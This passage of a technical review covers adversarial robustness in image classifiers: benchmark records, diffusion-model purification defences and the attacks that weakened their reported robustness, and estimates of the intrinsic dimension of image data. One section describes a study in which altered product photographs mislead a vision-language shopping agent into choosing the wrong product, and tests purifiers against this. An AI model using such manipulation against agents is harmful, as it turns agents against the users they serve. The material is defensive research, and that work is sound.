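The exact numbers are uncertain. Only three people took part, all researchers on the project, and they misclassified some of the images even before the attack. The attacks targeted the network, so 90.5% doesn't measure human accuracy against attacks designed for people. The agreement with the scaling law could partly be luck, since the curve extends far beyond any network the team trained.

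### The record in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models listed on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The best of the 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is MeanSparse, which has a robust accuracy of 75.3% and the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

| Network | Extra training images | Unperturbed images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best before generated data | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
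| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | – | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The record holder makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on unperturbed images as the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of them right. None of the entries Bunzel examined is from after 2024, so progress has slowed on this benchmark or moved elsewhere.

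Researchers in 2026 have looked for ways to improve robust training other than adding images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations, which improved adversarial training across several datasets. *Robust Alignment* (2026) tries to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with adversarial training. It compares methods on small networks, where established forms of adversarial training reach only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, so its results don't beat the record.

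## Purifying inputs with diffusion models, 2021–2026

The generative models that supply extra training images can also clean up a classifier's inputs while it is in use, an approach called purification. Defense-GAN and the other projection defences had tried this before adaptive attacks broke them in 2018. In 2021 two groups revived the idea with early relatives of diffusion models, and in 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which passes each input through a full diffusion model before an ordinary classifier sees it. Unlike adversarial training, purification doesn't require training the classifier against a particular kind of perturbation.

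### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to natural images and teach a network to estimate the noise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give the standard equations. After $t$ noising steps, an image $x$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

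where $\epsilon$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per pixel value, and the small constants $\beta_i$ set how much noise each step adds. As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 and the image fades into noise. The model reverses one step with

$$\hat x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(\hat x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\phi(\hat x_t, t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z$$

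Here $\epsilon_\phi$ is the network's estimate of the noise and $z$ is fresh noise. Each step therefore subtracts a little of the estimated noise, rescales the image and adds some new randomness. Repeating this from pure noise generates a new image. DiffPure starts partway through instead:

1. Add noise to the input up to a chosen level $t^*$.
2. Run the reverse steps from $t^*$ down to 0.
3. Classify the result.

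### How much noise is enough

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose $t^* = 100$ out of 1,000 steps. In a common schedule, $\beta_i$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which gives $\bar\alpha_{100} \approx 0.897$ and

$$x_{100} \approx 0.947\,x + 0.321\,\epsilon$$

The noising step keeps about 95% of the image's contrast. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063, which the noising step shrinks to 0.059. The noise added to each pixel value is typically more than five times as large as this.

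The perturbation is much less well hidden when one considers all 3,072 values together. Its $L_2$ length can be as much as 3.29, but the noise has a typical size of only 0.321 along any one direction, including the direction of the perturbation. The noisy versions of the clean and the perturbed image are therefore centred about ten standard deviations apart. For a perturbation $\delta$, the separation in standard deviations is

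$$r(t) = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

which falls to zero as $t$ grows. Nie and colleagues proved a corresponding result for whole distributions. As Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, summarise it, the distributions of clean and perturbed images converge as the noise increases. In the example above, however, the separation falls to one standard deviation only at about $t = 500$, when the image has lost 72% of its contrast. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the perturbation to disappear at the noise level that DiffPure uses.

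The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with data whose distribution has two peaks, at 1 and −1. If the noise moves a point far enough from the first peak, the reverse steps may take it to the second. Using less noise reduces this risk, but too little leaves the perturbation in place.

The best noise level also differs between images. Sun and colleagues found that $t^* = 100$ left too much of the perturbation in one image but destroyed too much of the content in others. In one case, the classifier labelled a purified image of a dog as a frog at $t^* = 100$ but recognised the dog at $t^* = 60$. The purified images can look the same to a person, so a convincing image does not prove that purification has worked.

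### What stronger tests left of DiffPure

DiffPure's reported robustness fell as the tests improved. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-evaluated it with better gradients. Du, Hill and Cai then used exact gradients in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same type of classifier, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

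| Test of DiffPure | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Approximate | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Approximate, from fewer and longer steps | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 42.8% |

The exact test used 510 images, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the difference between the last two results may be due to chance. Both results are close to the 45.8% that Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached years earlier. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the original paper reported 40.9% and 44.4% for two classifiers. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, though on only 100 images.

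Approximate gradients account for much of the difference. An attacker needs to know how a small change to the input affects the classifier's output after the noise and about a hundred denoising steps. Storing every intermediate result took too much memory, so researchers approximated the gradient. The crudest approximation assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged. If the resulting gradient points the wrong way, this causes gradient masking, as with PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Du and colleagues instead saved the intermediate images and recomputed the rest when needed, which took about twice as long but kept memory use constant.

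They also ran the crude approximation on the same images. DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy, compared with 41.8% under an otherwise similar attack that used exact gradients. The gap was as large for a 2021 purifier that used an energy-based model, a relative of diffusion models. Its original paper reported 54.9% accuracy under the crude approximation, but Du and colleagues reduced a slightly modified version to 6.1%. In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) listed this approximation as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

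Randomness also distorts the results. The purifier adds different noise each time, so the classifier may be right about an image on one run and wrong on the next. A gradient computed from one run only roughly matches those from other runs, so an attack that relies on too few runs will look weaker than it could be. Du and colleagues repeated an evaluation three times on the same 60 images, purifying each image once, and robust accuracy ranged from 48% to 58%.

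Randomness can also make an attack look too strong, if the tester counts the attack as successful whenever a single run misclassifies the image. DiffAttack had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and averaged the classifier's output over 50 purified copies of each image, accuracy was 61.6%. They argue that this average should count as the defence's prediction. Averaging also improved accuracy on unperturbed images, from 89.0% for a single run to 93.3%.

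### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues' method sets the noise level for each image using the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which points in the direction in which the probability density of images rises fastest. The score tends to be longer where natural images are rare, and Sun and colleagues found that its length increased with the size of the perturbation. Their method therefore adds more noise to images with longer scores. It can be combined with DiffPure or other purifiers.

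NADD (Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense) adds much more noise than DiffPure and then steers the reverse process. At each step, it combines the denoiser's direction with a pull towards a random point in a ring around the input. The ring is meant to keep the result far enough from the input to avoid copying the perturbation but close enough to preserve the class. The pull stops once little noise remains. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model reconstructed the perturbation. NADD takes about one second per ImageNet image, compared with 47 seconds for a purifier by Lee and Kim that runs the diffusion process eight times.

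Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, removed the randomness. Like PixelDefend, their method looks for a more probable image near the input. It minimizes the error that a trained score model makes when it reconstructs the image from noisy copies. If $s(x)$ is the score and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, this error is approximately

$$R(x) \approx D + \sigma^2\Big(\lVert s(x)\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x)\Big)$$

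for small $\sigma$. The squared length of the score is zero at a peak of the density. The trace adds up the curvature of the log-density in all $D$ directions and is negative at a peak, so the search tends to move towards peaks. A wider search removes more of the perturbation but also damages more clean images. Widening the radius from 2 to 3 raised robust accuracy from 48.2% to 69.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 85.7%.

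*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses models that reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations make the reconstruction much worse, apparently because they disrupt how the model relates patches to one another. The purifier changes the image step by step to reduce the reconstruction error. The best version uses a diffusion model also fine-tuned to help the classifier.

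All limits in the table are for $L_\infty$. An asterisk marks results that rest on approximate gradients.

| Method | Data and limit | Evaluation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-specific noise with DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent, averaged over random runs | 93.3% | 48.6%* |
| Sample-specific noise with DiffPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | Projected gradient descent, averaged over random runs | 70.3% | 33.7%* |
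| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent, averaged over random runs | 90.2% | 59.5% |
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 76.2% | 44.2% |
| PurSAMERE | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent with all random numbers known | 84.6% | 67.9%* |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent, averaged over random runs | 93.1% | 62.1% (see below) |

These figures are not enough to rank the methods. Sample-specific noise improved DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points but its robust accuracy by only 0.65, about as much as results varied between runs. NADD has the best-supported result on CIFAR-10, because its diffusion process is short enough to compute exact gradients. Its ImageNet result, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record, was measured only with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD's robust accuracy was 71.1% under AutoAttack but 59.5%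 under the other attack, so the ImageNet figure is probably too high as well.

PurSAMERE's result depends on the crude approximation that treats the purifier as if it did nothing when computing the attack's gradients. The method doesn't run a diffusion process, so evidence about diffusion purifiers may not fully apply to it. Still, a test with better gradients could lower the figure considerably.

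Dou and colleagues report exact gradients, but these may be no better than the crude approximation. Each purifying step changes the image by

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x)\big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ the step size. The sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its derivative is zero. Apart from clipping, the exact derivative of the whole step is the same as if the step had left the image unchanged. Du and colleagues encountered a similar problem in the energy-based purifier, whose network was built from units with sharp corners. They trained a version with smooth units, and exact gradients then reduced its accuracy to 6.1%, compared with 49.8% for the crude approximation. Replacing the sign function in AMRM-Pure with a smooth one would allow a similar test.

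An attacker may not need to know which purifier is in use. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples against one diffusion purifier and tried them on others, on simple filters and on image compression. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers were paired with the same classifier, which makes the attacker's task easier. But attacks made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers, so the shared classifier can't be the whole explanation. The results also suggest that choosing at random among several purifiers, as MagNet did with its autoencoders, would offer little protection if they all have similar weaknesses.

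### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

Yiming Liu and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance. Hoang and colleagues report that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.8% for one version of DiffPure and 5.0% for another. Liu and colleagues concluded that randomness is the main source of these purifiers' robustness.

These figures help explain how purification works, but they don't measure the danger in practice, because an attacker wouldn't normally know the random numbers. If the purifier reliably moved a perturbed image back to the right part of the data manifold, it should do so for almost any noise, including noise the attacker could predict. But an attacker who knows the noise can almost always find a perturbation that survives purification. The defence works mainly because few perturbations survive most random draws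 of the noise.

This robustness may be real, because averaging a classifier's output over many noisy versions of an image makes that output change less abruptly from one image to the next. Du and colleagues measured the 42.8% for such an average, under an attack that used exact gradients and also averaged over random runs.

A purifier evidently needs a suitable model of the data as well as randomness. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different image collections. Robust accuracy was 35.5% with a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself, 37.9% with one trained on a larger collection that combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, and only 7.7% with one trained on photographs of food, although that model also added random noise.

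### Do purifiers project onto a manifold?

Sun and colleagues describe purification as projecting the input back onto the manifold of clean data. In an ideal case, this is accurate. If $y$ is a natural image plus noise of size $\sigma$, the best estimate of the original, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y)$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of noisy images. Take the earlier example of two classes at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and suppose they are equally common. The formula then sends a noisy point $(u, v)$ to $(\tanh(u/\sigma^2),\, 0)$. It removes $v$ completely, however little noise there is. The first coordinate is less secure. A point at $u = 1$ moves to 0.999 when $\sigma = 0.5$ but to 0.24 when $\sigma = 2$, which is on neither class manifold. (A diffusion model's many small steps can carry such a point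 the rest of the way to one of the classes, but not always the right one.)

Real purifiers need far more noise than they would if images lay exactly on a thin manifold and the denoiser were perfect. In that case, a trace of noise would be enough to remove any off-manifold perturbation, and more would only risk changing the image's class. One possible reason the extra noise is needed is that natural images vary slightly in the directions that attackers use, so a good denoiser may preserve small differences there. Another is that the network has learned to denoise only natural images with random noise added. At low noise levels, a perturbed image differs from these, so the network's estimate can be wrong. The large separation at $t = 100$ makes the second explanation plausible.

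DiffPure, unlike a projection, gives a different output on each run and changes natural images. In Du and colleagues' tests, a single run lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 95.1% to 89.0%.

Purification usually does not restore the original image. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a median of 62% of the energy of a smooth, large-scale perturbation remained in product photographs after one purifier, and 91% after another. The model that read the purified photographs still usually chose the right product, so purification must have disrupted the perturbation's effect while leaving most of it in the image. These perturbations were larger and smoother than those in most CIFAR-10 experiments, and purifiers may remove more of a fine-grained one. "Projection" is therefore at best a loose description of purification. A purifier randomly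 alters the image and moves it towards more probable images, and the result can be easier to classify without being close to the original.

### Purifying the screens that AI agents read

In a November 2026 study, Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on the inputs of AI agents that read web pages as images and act on them. Third parties supply much of the content on these pages, so a seller could alter a product photograph to influence the agent's choice. Earlier tests of agents had covered defences such as image compression, blur and added noise, but not diffusion purifiers.

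The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. In one task, it saw a shop page of 960 × 540 pixels with five products and had to choose the one named in its instructions. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value. Changes of this size are easily visible, but people still recognised the products. In the other task, the agent answered questions about photographs that contained text, and the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255.

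Most purifiers shrink images to their diffusion model's input size, 256 × 256 pixels. This shrinking made small text unreadable and lowered accuracy on unperturbed photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Lin and colleagues instead divided each image into overlapping tiles and purified them at full resolution. Accuracy then fell by 4.0 points when the agent took a majority vote over 20 purified copies and by 10.8 points when it averaged over four.

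On the shop pages, an attacker who didn't know about the defence made an unprotected agent choose the wrong product on 43 of 60 pages. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly with each defence, and how much each one reduced accuracy on unaltered pages. The main purifier adds more noise to the parts of the page that receive more of the model's attention.

| Defence | Cost on unaltered pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
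|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier with two noise levels | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise elsewhere on the page | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Purifier with one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Noise without denoising | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The purifiers did much better than compression or noise alone, even against an attacker who knew about them. They also beat simple defences against an unaware attacker on a separate set of 273 pages with different products, where the main purifier kept 83.2% accuracy and the best comparable simple defence kept 44.0%. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave similar results.

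Adapting the noise level to each image did not help. Removing the attention-based noise levels barely changed the main purifier's results. Sun and colleagues' method kept 56.7% accuracy against the unaware attacker, while a fixed noise level that lost the same accuracy on unaltered pages kept 75.0%. The smooth perturbations looked so much like ordinary image content that the estimated noise level hardly rose.

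The study is limited because both models come from the same family, each task involves a single decision, and only 60 pages were available for most of the attacks. The accuracy figures for informed attackers are also upper bounds. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack on 20 pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for the purifier with one noise level and from 97.5% to 95% for the main one. These pages had resisted the shorter attack unusually well, so a longer attack may lower accuracy more on the rest. They did not report this check for the version with more noise, which had the best result against informed attackers.

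## Measured dimensions of image data and of classifiers' confident regions, 2016–2026

Most of the work described so far assumes that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013, final version 2016), Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan stated this assumption in a form that an algorithm can test.

They first had to limit the manifold's shape, because a single curve with enough turns can pass close to any finite set of points. In their test, the manifold has $d$ dimensions, a volume of at most $V$ and a reach of at least $\tau$. The reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has only one nearest point on it, so it is small if the manifold bends sharply or comes close to itself. A circle's reach is its radius, and two parallel sheets 0.2 apart have a reach of 0.1.

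Given data scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, the algorithm decides with high probability which of two statements is true:

- Some $d$-dimensional manifold with a volume of at most $CV$ and a reach of at least $\tau/C$ has an average squared distance from the data of at most $C\varepsilon$.
- No $d$-dimensional manifold with a volume of at most $V/C$ and a reach of at least $C\tau$ has an average squared distance of $\varepsilon/C$ or less.

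The constant $C$ depends only on $d$. In borderline cases both statements are true, and either answer counts as correct. For a fixed chance of error, the number of examples required is of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln^4\frac{N}{\varepsilon}, \qquad N = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^{d}} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right)$$

The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the ambient dimension $D$, so larger images need no additional examples, but it grows exponentially with $d$. With $V = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a two-dimensional surface takes about 200 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. With $d = 20$, $N$ alone is about $10^{30}$. The running time also grows exponentially with $n$, so nobody could run the test on a collection of photographs. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) proposes a more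 practical method without the same guarantee, which splits the data into smaller and smaller pieces and fits a flat surface to each.

### Estimating the dimension of image collections

Most researchers have instead assumed that a manifold exists and estimated its dimension from the distances between neighbouring examples. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each example to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball of radius $r_2/t$ has a fraction $t^{-d}$ of that volume, so

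$$\Pr\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}$$

The median ratio of the distance to an example's second-nearest neighbour to the distance to its nearest is 2 on a line and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of examples whose ratio is at most $\mu$, plotting $-\log(1 - F(\mu))$ against $\log\mu$ gives a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimate of the dimension $d$.

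The estimate is too low when the examples are sparse. A 20-dimensional cube has about a million corners, so a million examples provide only about one per corner. With more dimensions, even the distance between nearest neighbours is almost the full width of the data. The balls then extend beyond the edge of the data, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes. The estimate converges to the true dimension as the sample grows, but the number of examples needed increases exponentially with $d$.

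*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used an older estimator, which takes the distance formula from Ma and colleagues' attack detector and averages it over a whole dataset. The ranges in the table come from varying the number of neighbours between 3 and 20.

| Data | Ambient dimension | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
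| House numbers | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on images from a GAN, letting only some entries of its latent vector vary to put an upper limit on the images' dimension. With ten free entries, the estimates for pictures of one dog breed were close to 10. With 64 they ranged from 20 to 32, and with 128 they were about the same. Some free entries may have little effect on the generated images, so part of this gap could reflect a lower true dimension rather than an error in the estimator. A second test avoided this ambiguity by adding noise with 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10. The true dimension was then at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197.

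Estimates can also be too high. Strictly speaking, a finite set of letters in different typefaces has dimension zero, because no letter can change gradually into another. Yet the estimates for the FONTS letters without any shifts or rotations were between 1.8 and 3.2. An estimator can only measure how the data vary at the scale of the gaps between examples. Estimators also disagree widely. On CIFAR-10, four of them gave 7, 11, 21 and 96.

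Explanations based on codimension are fairly safe even if the estimates of intrinsic dimension are too low. If CIFAR-10 had 200 intrinsic dimensions, more than 2,800 directions would still lead off the manifold. The argument from spheres is more sensitive to the estimates because, in that argument, a higher intrinsic dimension forces errors closer to most points. The low estimates count against it as an explanation of adversarial examples in photographs, but they are biased downward, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

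Pope and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images to see which dimension affects ordinary accuracy. Images generated with more free entries required more training examples, while enlarging the images made almost no difference. Haldar and colleagues later found that larger images made networks easier to fool at the same $L_\infty$ limit. The ambient dimension can therefore affect robustness even where it barely affects ordinary learning.

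### One manifold or several

None of these estimates shows that each class has its own manifold. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, tested whether image datasets consist of several disconnected manifolds with different dimensions. A single continuous generator always connects the classes it covers, so a separate generator for each class should perform better if the classes are disconnected.

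They compared the two arrangements with the same total computation, using a type of autoencoder that can generate images. As a control, they trained separate generators on random groups of images. The table gives the FID (lower is better).

| Generators | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
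| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |

Brown and colleagues consider these results strong support for disconnected classes, but the separate generators clearly did better on only three of the five datasets. On the house numbers, random groups scored at least as well as classes, and the margins of error are large. On CIFAR-100, separating the classes made the images much worse. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class, but generators trained on random groups of about the same size did no worse than a single generator. Groups found by a clustering algorithm scored 134.3, so CIFAR-100 may consist of separate pieces that don't match its classes.

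Even a clear improvement can't prove that there is a gap between classes. A generator that draws only 2s has an easier task than one that also draws 8s, whether or not some ambiguous digits connect the two classes. The random groups control for the number of generators but not for this difference in difficulty. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, may overlap.

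The evidence that classes differ in dimension is more consistent. Estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except the house-number dataset. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimates were harder to classify, but the correlation between estimated dimension and accuracy was about −0.24 to −0.27, so dimension accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites Brown and colleagues' work as the empirical evidence for a union of manifolds.

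### The distance between classes

Projection defences and robust classifiers need class manifolds that are more than twice the attacker's limit apart, not just disconnected. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the pairs of images from different classes that were closest in $L_\infty$ distance.

| Data | Usual attack limit | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
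|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are more than twice the limit when a few faulty images are excluded. The house-number images, for example, included one that appeared twice with different labels and one that was mostly noise.

Yang and colleagues proved that such a separation allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If members of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, assigning each input to the class with the closest member gives the right answer under any perturbation smaller than $r$. The boundary of this classifier is the decision axis that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had described. Yang and colleagues concluded, contrary to some earlier theories, that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and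 they attributed the loss of accuracy in practice partly to overfitting. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test results.

The theorem, however, applies to all possible members of each class, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. An $L_\infty$ distance of 0.212 only means that the largest difference among the 3,072 colour values is 54 brightness steps, which is unsurprising for two unrelated photographs. And 60,000 images cover a 20-dimensional manifold so sparsely that the closest pair in the sample may be much further apart than the closest points on the manifolds. Within the usual limit, Bartoldson and colleagues' attacks turned some CIFAR-10 photographs into pictures that people assigned to a different class, which also suggests that the classes are closer together than the measured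 distances.

A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable. The measurements show that test images are far from training images of other classes, but they don't show that test images are close to training images of their own class. A learner that has only the training images therefore can't simply copy the classifier in the proof. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always learns a perfectly accurate one. It argues that these conditions still don't guarantee that any algorithm can learn the robust classifier.

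Network size could be another obstacle. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, cite a proof that robust classifiers for separated data can require networks whose size grows exponentially with $D$. They show that far smaller networks are enough if the function to be learned is smooth, with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of training examples. (They overstate the separation of CIFAR-10 by a factor of two, because they take 0.212 to be half the distance between classes.)

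### The spread of a network's confident inputs

The measurements so far concern natural images. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues applied similar tools to the inputs that a network accepts as members of a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : F_c(x) > 0.9\}$$

where $F_c(x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class. These are the confident regions that Wu and colleagues had wanted to keep close to the class manifolds.

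To sample such a region, they start from an image of random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keep all values within the valid range, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this gives up to a million images per class. To measure how widely these spread, Salvatore and colleagues use the participation ratio

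$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots + \lambda_D^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If $m$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is exactly $m$. If one direction has a variance of 1 and the other 3,071 have variances of 0.001, it is about 16.5, because the weak directions count for little. The ratio doesn't account for curvature. Points on a circle have a ratio of 2 although the circle has only one dimension.

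| Network | Ambient dimension | Ratio for natural images of a class | Ratio for confident inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The two-nearest-neighbour estimates showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, they were about 20 for natural images, at least 500 for the ordinary network's confident inputs and about 150 for the most robust networks' confident inputs.

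Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They argue that adversarial examples exist because each class's region fills so much of the ambient space that every image is close to it. Making networks robust would then require reducing the dimension of these regions to roughly that of natural images.

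The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower ratios. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and described the negative correlation as clear, but didn't report a coefficient. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all its sampled images looked like noise. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were between 80 and 140, and the samples for these classes were recognisable animals. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

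A simple model illustrates the link between dimension and distance. Let the confident region be a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the $D - d$ directions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend. The image and the ellipsoid's centre each have a variance of 1/12 per direction, so their squared difference is 1/6 on average. This term is 509 for $d = 20$ and 2 for $d = 3{,}060$. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own directions, if the image lies beyond its surface.

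In measurements on real networks, the squared distance from noise to the confident region fell from about 600 towards zero as the region's dimension increased. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern.

### What the participation ratio measures

The figure of 3,060 is not a dimension in the same sense as $d$, because the strict dimension of any non-empty confident region is 3,072. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if the network gives a class a probability above 0.9 for one image, it also does so for all sufficiently similar images. The region therefore extends at least slightly in every direction. This is also true of the most robust network, and of people, who still recognise a cat after a slight change to any pixel.

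The participation ratio measures how evenly the sampled images spread over the available directions. Suppose the pixel values in photographs of cats have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the photographs have a participation ratio of 10. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 to every value gives the collection the full 3,072 dimensions but raises the ratio only to about 10.1. A high ratio therefore doesn't by itself imply an exponentially larger volume. At most one class can have a probability above 0.9, so the ten confident regions of a CIFAR-10 network don't overlap and can't each fill nearly all of the image space, contrary to what Salvatore and colleagues suggest.

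The ratio also depends on where the sampling starts. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about

$$\frac{3{,}072}{1 + 3{,}072/10^6} \approx 3{,}063$$

The ordinary network's figure is almost the same, so the search evidently changed the noise very little before the network became confident. The images' variance is consistent with this, since it was nearly equal in all directions at roughly 0.1, close to the 0.083 of uniform noise. For ordinary networks, the experiment shows that noise images are close to images that the network confidently assigns to any given class, which fits the earlier finding that a search near noise easily raises confidence. The ratio for natural images, however, comes from photographs that someone chose to take. A fairer comparison would start the network's search from photographs, or ask people which altered noise images they accept.

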